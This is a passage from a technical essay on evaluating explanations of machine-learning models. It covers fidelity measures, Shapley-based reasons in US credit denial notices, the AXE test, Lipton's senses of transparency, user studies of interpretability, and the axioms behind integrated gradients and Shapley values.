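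The credit example is good evidence against measurement error as the main cause. We know the model completely and the arithmetic is exact, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness still favour different rationales. Measurement error can still occur once people have agreed on what to measure. Two auditors might both compare an applicant with people who only just qualified, but draw different samples. Larger samples should bring their results together. Shanklin and colleagues accept that differences in some choices, such as the reference values for removed features, could count either as measurement error or as differences in what is being measured.

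Their case against rival concepts is weaker. They point out that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, because each judges explanations by the model's outputs for the real and altered inputs. But a measure fits their common form only if it uses the model through those outputs, so the agreement partly results from how they chose the measures. They mention a possible rival account, on which an explanation is accurate only if the model's internal computation runs through it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer definition of fidelity is close to that account. No measure in the table could distinguish a program that looks up sums from one that carries digits, because their outputs are always the same.

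Shanklin and colleagues limit their claim to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and their better argument for it doesn't rely on the table. A list such as (2, 2, 3, 2.5) can be read as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the factors, or just a way to pick out the top two. The list doesn't determine which reading is right, so there is nothing definite to test until people choose one. The same may be true of other explanations, including chain of thought, for which tests also disagree, but that would need a separate argument.

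If they are right, people should look for the measure that suits their purpose rather than for a single correct one. A company could then choose whichever measure makes its explanations look best, so Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report the choices behind a measure and the reasons for them.

### What a credit denial notice should name

US notices of credit denial show how far a real setting can narrow the choice. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons in these notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has three steps:

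1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors, using Shapley values.
3. Name the factors with the largest shares.

When two factors interact, each factor's share is the average of the change it makes when the other is present and the change it makes when the other is absent. In the credit example, a short history adds 4 if utilisation is already high and 0 if it is not, so its share is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. The four shares are (2, 2, 3, 2.5), so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries.

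Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way amounts to using a particular measure of fidelity. The measure switches groups of factors to the reference values and correlates the drop in score with the fraction of the notice's reasons in each group. The group weights come from the Shapley value. With four factors, for example, any single factor or group of three gets twice the weight of any pair. They then ask whether the law or the purpose of the notices supports the procedure's choices.

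Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that these duties apply fully when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in force.

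Shanklin and colleagues also find good grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and Congress wanted notices to help people understand where they fell short. Comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified serves that purpose better than comparing them with an ideal borrower. In the official interpretation, one example method compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The rules therefore allow a near-line reference but do not require it, and the case for using one rests mostly on the purpose of the notice.

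The choice of reference applicant can easily change the reasons given. Suppose the reference applicant also has a short credit history but no other problems. History explains none of the difference between the two applicants, and high utilisation accounts for the full 4 points. The shares become (0, 4, 3, 2.5), and the notice lists utilisation and delinquency. Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference. They discuss several, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

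*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that shares that add up exactly show only that the calculation accounts for the whole difference from the chosen reference, not that the reference was appropriate. Lenders often group related fields, and an applicant who sees a large share for "revolving credit" can't tell whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Grouping can also change which reasons come first. If the lender in the original example treated history and utilisation as one factor, that factor would have a share of 4 and head the list.

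Neither the rules nor the purposes settle how to treat joint effects. Splitting the 4 points between history and utilisation avoids counting the same effect twice, which is a reason to use Shapley values if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But the notice doesn't report shares, and it is also meant to help applicants find errors. If the utilisation figure were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other entry except history. A notice that named only delinquency and inquiries would give the applicant no reason to check the utilisation figure.

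The choice could decide whether an applicant who follows the notice gets a loan. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is no more than 3 points above the reference applicant's. An applicant who fixed delinquency and inquiries would still be 4 points above and would be refused again. Fixing delinquency and utilisation instead would reduce the gap to 2.5 points, and the lender would approve the loan.

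But lenders shouldn't simply rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. In the example, that would put history and utilisation at the top, and fixing both would lower the score by only 4, the smallest drop of any pair. Shanklin and colleagues give another counterexample, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit for it, whereas Shapley values would give each of them half. The purposes of the notice are reasons against some rankings, but they don't provide a rule for choosing one.

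### The problem of unnatural inputs

All eight measures also rely on made-up inputs. Suppose an applicant's record shows a balance of 9,000, a limit of 10,000 and utilisation of 90 per cent. Changing only the balance, to the reference value of 500, produces a record that no applicant could have, because utilisation would then be 5 per cent. The training data contained nothing like this record, so the model's score for it may tell us little about how the model treats real people. Deleting words from a review can similarly produce a text unlike any in the classifier's training data. If the classifier's confidence then falls, the cause may be that the deleted words mattered or that the remaining text is unusual.

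Deleting parts of a photograph can also remove too little. Yeh and colleagues note that removing scattered pixels loses hardly any information because the neighbouring pixels remain, so they remove whole squares instead. Another procedure, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with features missing. This makes the missing features familiar to the model, but the result describes the retrained model rather than the original.

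Dasgupta and colleagues' version of sufficiency avoids the problem by using inputs from the population where the system will work, but it needs enough of those inputs to share an explanation. They prove that nobody can verify the fidelity of explanations by sampling if the explanations are so specific that hardly any two inputs share one.

### Evaluation on real inputs only

Rawal and colleagues base AXE, their test on unaltered inputs, on three principles for judging explanations of individual predictions:

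- *Local contextualisation*: the best explanation should be able to change when the input changes.
- *Model relativism*: the best explanation should be able to change when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

The first two principles rule out some common comparisons with an answer key. For a linear model, researchers often treat the coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction, even though the inputs differ. Many of the scores they then calculate depend only on the ranking or signs of the features. These scores cannot distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature matters far more in the second model.

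AXE works as follows:

1. For each real case, take the few features with the largest attribution scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the real cases that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses only the first of two features and data that fall into four clusters. An explanation that names the first feature gets an AXE score close to 1, because nearly all the neighbours have the same output as the original case. One that names the second scores about 0.5, because the neighbours' outputs are mixed. PGI gives both explanations zero when the noise is small, because changing either feature slightly leaves the output the same. Enough noise to reveal the difference also produces more inputs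 unlike the data.

Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on models that based their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but were built so that LIME or SHAP could present a harmless feature as the most important. They wrote accurate and misleading explanations by hand and checked whether each measure gave the accurate ones a higher average score. AXE did so in all ten tests, which used three data sets on lending and crime. PGI failed in three tests and PGU in seven. In one lending test, PGI gave the misleading explanation 0.148 and the accurate one 0.032. They attribute these failures to PGI and PGU depending on artificial inputs, much as LIME and SHAP do.

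The result is strong evidence against relying on PGI or PGU when a company might want to hide something, but weaker evidence for AXE in ordinary cases. Each model's decisions depended on a single feature, so that feature could predict nearly all of them. Honest explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, while the harmless features scored no higher than 0.765. Most models use many features, so the gap between good and bad explanations may be much smaller for them.

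AXE also uses only the size of the numbers in an explanation. It ignores the signs that some explanations include to show whether a feature counted for or against a prediction. In the diabetes case, SHAP and integrated gradients gave opposite signs to the patient's body mass index. AXE gave SHAP 1.0 and integrated gradients 0.8, but these scores don't settle which sign is right, because reversing every sign in the SHAP explanation would leave its score at 1.0.

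Correlated features remain a harder problem for AXE. If a lender's records contain both gender and a title such as "Mr" or "Ms", an explanation that names the title would score about as well as one that names gender, even if the model uses gender alone. To find out which field the model uses, someone has to change one but not the other, even though the resulting record may not resemble any real applicant's.

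## Transparency and interpretability, and how each differs from fidelity

An auditor who can change any field in a lender's records and rerun the model can test whether an explanation of it is accurate. That access doesn't mean the auditor understands the model, or that an applicant could follow an accurate explanation of it. A model's owner can open it to inspection and still give only false explanations of it, and readers can fully understand an explanation that misdescribes the model.

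### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three things that people mean when they call a model transparent.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A loan rule with three conditions easily meets this standard. Whether a decision tree meets it may depend on whether we count all the branches or only those each applicant passes through, since a tree can have thousands of branches while each applicant passes through only ten.

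*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" at one branch of a tree. Anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fail this test. A part's meaning can also be less stable than it looks. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) adds that a large weight may explain little if its feature has the same value in 95 per cent of cases.

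*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Two later papers, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), instead use the term for the finished model's procedure from input to output, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

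Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable or algorithmically transparent. Suppose a bank uses the rule "refuse if v07 is above 3". Anyone can apply it in seconds without knowing what v07 stands for, and the bank may have found the rule through a search that nobody can analyse. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, instead treats the three properties as levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

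Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they often need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as a network, which makes them less decomposable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a small neural network.

### Disclosure is something else

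A company discloses a model by publishing its weights or documentation. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, report that some researchers in human-computer interaction count information about training data, performance and uncertainty as part of transparency. This information helps people decide how much to rely on a model, but it doesn't describe how the model gets from an input to an output.

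If a bank keeps a three-rule scorecard secret, its staff can work through it by hand but applicants can't see it. Conversely, anyone can download an open-weight language model with billions of parameters, but nobody can work through its calculations by hand. A company could therefore comply fully with a legal duty to publish documentation even if nobody, including its own engineers, understood the model.

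Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, call a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. They see no practical need to treat access to the model as a separate criterion, arguing that a lack of access limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model, which fidelity already covers. But secrecy mainly limits what outsiders can find out and check, and an insider's explanation of a secret model can be exactly right.

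### Interpretability depends on the reader and the task

To call an explanation interpretable, we have to say who can use it and what for. A heat map on a radiology image may make sense to a doctor and mean nothing to a patient, even though it is equally accurate for both. The reader's purpose matters too. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the decision.

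One common measure is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability as well, though it differs from Lipton's sense, because the reader doesn't have to work through the model's calculations. The usual score is a difference:

*gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it*

The subtraction matters because some readers can already predict the model fairly well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had language models answer yes/no questions and explain their answers. The judges, who were people and other language models, then predicted each model's answer to an altered question. The explanations helped both groups. The average gain was 30 to 32 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 to 16 for a stronger one, which predicted better without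 explanations. Both judges read the same explanations, so the gain depended partly on the reader.

Accurate prediction still doesn't prove that a reader understands the model. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with heat maps of known accuracy, 51 participants saw fully correct heat maps, and 23 of them correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the simulated AI used, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

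Participants' sense of their own understanding was even less reliable. Among those whose heat maps were only 55 per cent correct, average accuracy was 52.5 per cent, barely above guessing, yet 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those with fully correct heat maps, 59 per cent agreed. Participants' ratings of their understanding tracked their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct.

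### Predicting a model and making decisions with it

People usually use an explanation to help them make a decision of their own, and rarely just to guess what a model will output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from one of these tasks carry over to the other. Participants saw photographs of meals. In the prediction task, 183 participants said whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a certain percentage. In the decision task, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and explanations to help.

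Some explanations showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction task, participants were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the AI that gave examples. In the decision task, most preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants were right only 48 per cent of the time with ingredients, compared with 63 per cent with examples.

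The prediction task therefore missed a difference that mattered for catching errors, and people in the decision task preferred the explanations that helped them less with this. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is mental effort. Participants have to study the explanation to do a prediction task, but someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add that prediction tasks may not test what users need to know. To decide when to overrule an AI, a user needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, so they suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

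One study of meals and a simulated AI shows that success in prediction tasks needs separate support before anyone treats it as evidence about real decisions, though it can't show that such tasks always mislead. The experiments by Baer and colleagues and by Hong and Roth don't provide that support, because their participants and judges also only predicted outputs.

### Four hard cases

A linear model with 10,000 features multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Its list of coefficients describes the model exactly, but a person who needed five seconds for each multiplication would take almost 14 hours to check one prediction. The same list can be easy to use for a narrower task, such as finding out how an extra 1,000 of income changes the score, because the reader needs only one coefficient.

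Open weights that nobody can understand are an exact record of the model, but they don't explain why it behaves as it does, so there is no explanation yet to judge for fidelity.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant "we refused you because of missed payments" when the model based the refusal on the applicant's postcode. The applicant understands the explanation but has a false belief about how the model decided. If people in the affected postcodes also tend to miss payments, the false explanation may still help the applicant predict other refusals.

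The last case is an exact description of a circuit, meaning a set of internal units and connections that together produce a behaviour. If the description runs to thousands of pages, nobody can keep all of it in mind, but an engineer may understand the two pages about one unit and use them to find a fault.

| Case | Transparency | Interpretability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 10,000 features | Well-understood training; meaningful parts if the features are meaningful; too long to step through | Poor for whole predictions, good for single features | Exact |
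| Open weights that nobody can read | Full disclosure, but none of Lipton's three senses | Almost none | No explanation to judge |
| Short, clear, false explanation | Depends on the model | High for the explanation, low for the model | None on the point in question |
| Exact circuit description, too long to follow | Meaningful parts; too long to step through | Poor for the whole, possibly good for a part | High |

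### Do fidelity and simplicity conflict?

Markus and colleagues call it a challenge to achieve interpretability and fidelity together, and Liao and colleagues suggest that a layperson may accept a less accurate explanation if it is more compact. The case for an unavoidable trade-off goes roughly like this:

1. A reader can follow only a limited amount of detail.
2. The model contains more detail than that.
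3. An explanation with less detail than the model must misdescribe it.
4. Readers must therefore choose between an explanation they can follow and one that is accurate.

The first premise is true, although the limit varies with the reader's training, time and tools. The second premise is true of large neural networks but not of every model a bank or hospital uses. It also matters less than it seems, because a reader with a specific question needs only the relevant part of the model.

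The third premise equates leaving something out with getting it wrong, as does Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into completeness (the explanation contains enough to compute the output for any input) and soundness (its claims about the model are true). Cutting detail reduces completeness but not necessarily soundness. The premise does hold for a simple model that stands in for the original and must give an output for every input.

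Even when an explanation is a complete stand-in for the model, how long it must be to be accurate depends on the terms it can use. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income. A decision tree that can test only debts or income separately has to approximate this rule in steps, such as "income below 20,000 and debts above 8,000". Each added step makes the tree more accurate but harder to read. If the explanation can use the ratio of debt to income, a single line reproduces every decision, so the better abstraction improves both fidelity and simplicity. This doesn't settle whether the new rule's shortness is also evidence that the model works this way.

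New terms can also hide complexity. If we define an applicant's "risk index" as the network's own score, then "refuse if the risk index is too high" is short and exact but explains nothing. An explanation's complexity therefore includes what the reader must learn to apply its new terms without running the model.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives some evidence that the choice of unit matters. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method identified the parts of each passage that most influenced each answer. Another language model then tried to predict the answers to further questions about the same passages. Naming the most influential sentence raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model that gave the answers. Naming individual words changed it by at most about one point in either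 direction. Naming both the sentence and its key words raised it by only 8 to 9 points, so the extra detail made the explanation less useful. Rewriting the attribution results as more fluent prose gave a gain of only about 2 points. The experiment measured prediction and not fidelity, so it supports only half of the claim that a better abstraction can improve both.

### The 2024 framework and the place of plausibility

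Pinto and Paquette, who study educational software, tried to combine these criteria in a hierarchy. In their framework, a useful explanation needs a minimum level of both fidelity and intelligibility, which are independent of each other. Intelligibility is how well the intended readers can understand the explanation. Fidelity requires stability (similar explanations for similar inputs), and intelligibility requires plausibility (agreement with human intuition).

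The two main requirements are sound. A teacher can't use an accurate explanation they don't understand, and a clear but false one may lead them to help the wrong student. Stability is a weaker requirement than the framework suggests, because an accurate explanation of an erratic model will also be erratic. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge a possible exception for models that fit their training data too closely.

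Plausibility is harder to defend as a condition. Lipton warns that developers who try to satisfy users may end up with "misleading but plausible explanations", and compares these to university officials' explanations of admissions decisions, which cite "leadership" or "originality" but often disguise discrimination. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer, which found that people accept "placebic" information as long as it has the form of an explanation. These warnings don't refute the framework, because it also requires fidelity, which a plausible falsehood lacks.

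Explanations that are true but implausible are a more serious problem for the framework, which implies that they are unintelligible and therefore useless. Anyone can understand a heat map showing that a cancer classifier relied on the hospital's name, and the map is useful because the reason is absurd. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that an accurate but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. Their example of a nonsensical explanation is that a student is disengaged because they did well on a problem. A teacher would understand that claim immediately and suspect the model.

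A better requirement would be that an explanation use terms its readers know. Plausibility can then help people decide when to investigate. If an accurate reason looks absurd, someone should examine the model.

Pinto and Paquette's questionnaire also shows why understanding and plausibility should be judged separately. It tests people's understanding of a neural network that detects students who exploit tutoring software instead of learning from it. Participants see patterns of features labelled only v01 to v24, then predict the network's output or choose a change that would reverse it. Pinto and Paquette admit that people could succeed without knowing what the features mean, and that the questionnaire can't assess plausibility. They also treat success as evidence of fidelity, but correct predictions are evidence only of output fidelity.

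### What evaluators can measure without people

A computer can count the words, rules or features in an explanation. A high count can show that the explanation is too long for anyone to work through, but a low count doesn't show that anyone understands it. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview, compares two small decision trees that have the same number of nodes and recognise handwritten digits. One uses features such as the number of corners, and a reader can see why that might separate a 4 from a 7. The other uses the brightness of individual pixels and is more accurate, but nobody can tell from looking at it why those pixels matter.

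Researchers have to question people to find out whether they understand the parts. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no standard procedure for this. In its survey, people chose a formula's output from several options and answered questions about what happens when one variable changes.

Automated simulation replaces the human reader with another model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a separate model for each explanation method and uses its prediction scores to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people, because earlier work found the two to be correlated. This makes large comparisons practical, but a language model may predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

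Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where language models had to predict text classifiers' outputs. On several data sets, simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. The simulators therefore shared many of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly. The gains were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

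One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the simulator needs the explanations to work out what each label means. With the names hidden, Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, for example "surgeon" for a text the classifier had labelled as being about a surgeon. It outscored every other concept-based method, although it contains no information about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such an explanation in every test with hidden class names, using several simulators, and testing more of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

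Hong and Roth's experiment with Wikipedia passages raises a similar doubt about language models' own reasoning. Chain of thought improved predictions of the models' answers the most, by 18 to 24 points. But the reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 on average. Much of the benefit evidently came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model. Hong and Roth also trained small models on the explanations instead of showing them to a judge. For attributions, the two procedures often gave different results about which explanations helped most.

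We cannot use any of these measures to determine whether a loan applicant will understand a notice, or whether a busy doctor will study a heat map closely enough to catch an error. Even studies with people can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. When Buçinca and colleagues repeated their decision task with 11 people who had to think aloud, eight preferred the AI that gave examples, as most participants had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud had probably made them consider the explanations more carefully than they would when simply making a decision.

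## Testing attribution methods against axioms

To test an attribution method against an axiom, a researcher states a property that every good attribution should have, then either proves that the method satisfies it for every model and input or finds a counterexample. This requires neither readers nor a set of test cases.

For instance, suppose an input differs from the baseline (the reference input) in only one feature, and the model's output differs too. That feature should then get a score other than zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients lack this property, using a network with a single input:

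*f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)*

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) therefore rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has changed by 1, and only *x* can be responsible. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and a method that uses this gradient for attribution gives *x* no credit.

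A performance test would instead measure how well gradients do on average over some collection of models and inputs, and the result might differ for another collection. The counterexample proves that gradients lack the property, and a proof that another method has it would apply even to models not yet built. However, neither measures how often a fault occurs in practice or how much harm it does.

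### The main axioms

Five axioms come up most often:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. If an applicant gets 9 points and the baseline applicant gets 4, the scores add up to 5.
- *Dummy*: a feature that can't affect the output gets zero. In a model that computes 2 × income, age gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: features with equal roles and equal values get equal scores. If a model multiplies two on/off features and both are on, each gets half the credit.
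- *Additivity*: if a model adds up the outputs of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. If income scores 1 in one model and 2 in the other, it scores 3 in the combined model.
- *Implementation invariance*: networks that compute the same function get the same scores. A network that looks up 27 + 35 in a table and one that carries digits must get identical attributions.

### How the axioms lead to the Shapley value

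If each feature is either "on" (at its actual value) or "off" (at the baseline), the first four axioms leave only one possible method. Suppose that turning on the first of two features adds *a* to the output, turning on the second adds *b*, and having both on adds a further *c*. This model is the sum of three simpler ones:

1. The first model adds *a* when the first feature is on. The second feature is a dummy here, so completeness gives all of *a* to the first.
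2. The second model adds *b* when the second feature is on. By the same reasoning, the second feature gets all of *b*.
3. The third model adds *c* only when both are on. The features have equal roles, so symmetry and completeness give each of them *c*/2.

By additivity, the first feature gets *a + c*/2 and the second gets *b + c*/2, which are their Shapley values. The same argument works for any number of features, because every on/off model is a sum of joint effects, each split equally among the features involved. This is why a short history and high utilisation get 2 points each in the credit example.

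The argument assumes that we know the model's output for every combination of features, but most models can't run with a feature missing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill in missing values from a population. The *interventional* way draws them without regard to the known values, while the *observational* way draws values typical of people who share the known ones. The two ways give different sets of Shapley values, and each set satisfies the four axioms for its own table of outputs.

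Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional Shapley value for body mass index was zero, but the observational value was nonzero because body mass index correlates with features that the model uses. Observational values therefore break the dummy axiom if we apply it to the model itself. Chen and colleagues think they can still help show whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. Interventional values also have a drawback, since computing them can involve running the model on combinations of feature values that no real person has. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two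 as controversial.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to satisfy their axioms. The score of feature *i*, for an input *x* and a baseline *x′*, is

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x*

For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image. The program brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph, recording the gradient for each pixel at each step. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's total change. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and *x* changes by 2, so *x* correctly gets a score of 1.

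Integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a single baseline both satisfy all five axioms when we apply them to the model's function, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit, because it is always the smaller one on the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5, because the output rises only once both have changed from their baseline values to their input values. The uniqueness proof for the Shapley value treats each feature as either "off" or "on", so the two have equal roles. Symmetry at the level of the model does not require equal credit here, because the features have different values, 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They have a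 practical reason to prefer their method for images, since it needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while the Shapley value depends on the orders in which features are switched on, and a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try.

They also claimed that integrated gradients is unique among path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to both steps of the proof. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) refutes a similar claim with a path that doubles back. The method using this path satisfies the stated axioms, but it can give negative scores where methods whose paths never double back cannot.

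Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by adding axioms. One forbids negative scores when no feature lowers the output as it moves from its baseline to its actual value. This repairs the mathematics, but the case for integrated gradients now depends on more axioms. The method can also fail to produce any scores. If a model outputs the larger of two features and both go from 0 to 1, the features are equal along the whole path, and the gradient does not exist where they are equal.

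### What implementation invariance rules out

Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance by pointing out that training can produce different parameter values that compute the same function. They consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on which values training produced. Their objection is reasonable if the question is how the output depends on the input.

Implementation invariance is the wrong requirement if the question is how the network arrives at its output, because scores that are the same for both adding programs can't show which process produced the output. But breaking the axiom doesn't give a method process fidelity. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions back through a network layer by layer, both break it. Their approximations can make scores differ between equivalent networks without correctly describing the steps of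 either one.

### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can be no better than guesses. Their theorem, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, has three conditions:

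1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, but within a wider interval of possible values. A single training example outside the neighbourhood is enough.
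3. The range of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in the ways the user wants to tell apart within the neighbourhood, combined with any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any two ways in which the model might respond to the feature within the neighbourhood, such as rising and falling. A user who sees only the attribution has to decide which is the case. The theorem states that

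*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no method of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

For example, suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income, the applicant earns 30,000 and the baseline applicant earns 10,000. In one model, the score rises steadily from 3 at 10,000 to 5 at 30,000 and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 3 at 10,000 to 7 at 25,000, then falls to 5 at 30,000 and keeps falling. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 5 − 3 = 2 in both models, yet a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score under the first and lower it under the second. The general proof extends this to any pair of behaviours by keeping the model unchanged near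 the applicant and altering it further away until the attribution has the desired value.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks might rarely behave that way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They tested whether each method's scores could show, for individual features, whether raising the value would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were comparable to guessing on images. These experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem, although they cover only small standard data sets and two ways of using the scores.

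Attributions still have several uses. If the model is linear, they recover its behaviour correctly. For extremely small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, although complete and linear methods may still not. The theorem also doesn't affect using attributions to account for a difference that has already occurred. In the example, income still accounts for the full 2-point difference between the applicant and the baseline.

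Attributions can also help researchers decide what to test. To find out how changing an input affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

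### Suppressor variables

The axioms can also force a result that many people would consider wrong. Suppose a model has to predict a signal from two features:

*A = signal + noise*

*B = noise*

The best linear model computes *A − B*, which cancels the noise and recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call *B* a suppressor variable, because it carries no information about the target on its own but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) gives a medical example. The risk of a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. But normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age.

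If the signal is 1 and the noise is 6, then *A* is 7 and *B* is 6. For linear models, Chen and colleagues give a feature's interventional Shapley value as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean. If both means are zero, *A* gets 7 and *B* gets −6. *B* looks nearly as important as *A*, although it is unrelated to the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same model to warn against reading coefficients as importance, since *A* and *B* have coefficients of equal size.

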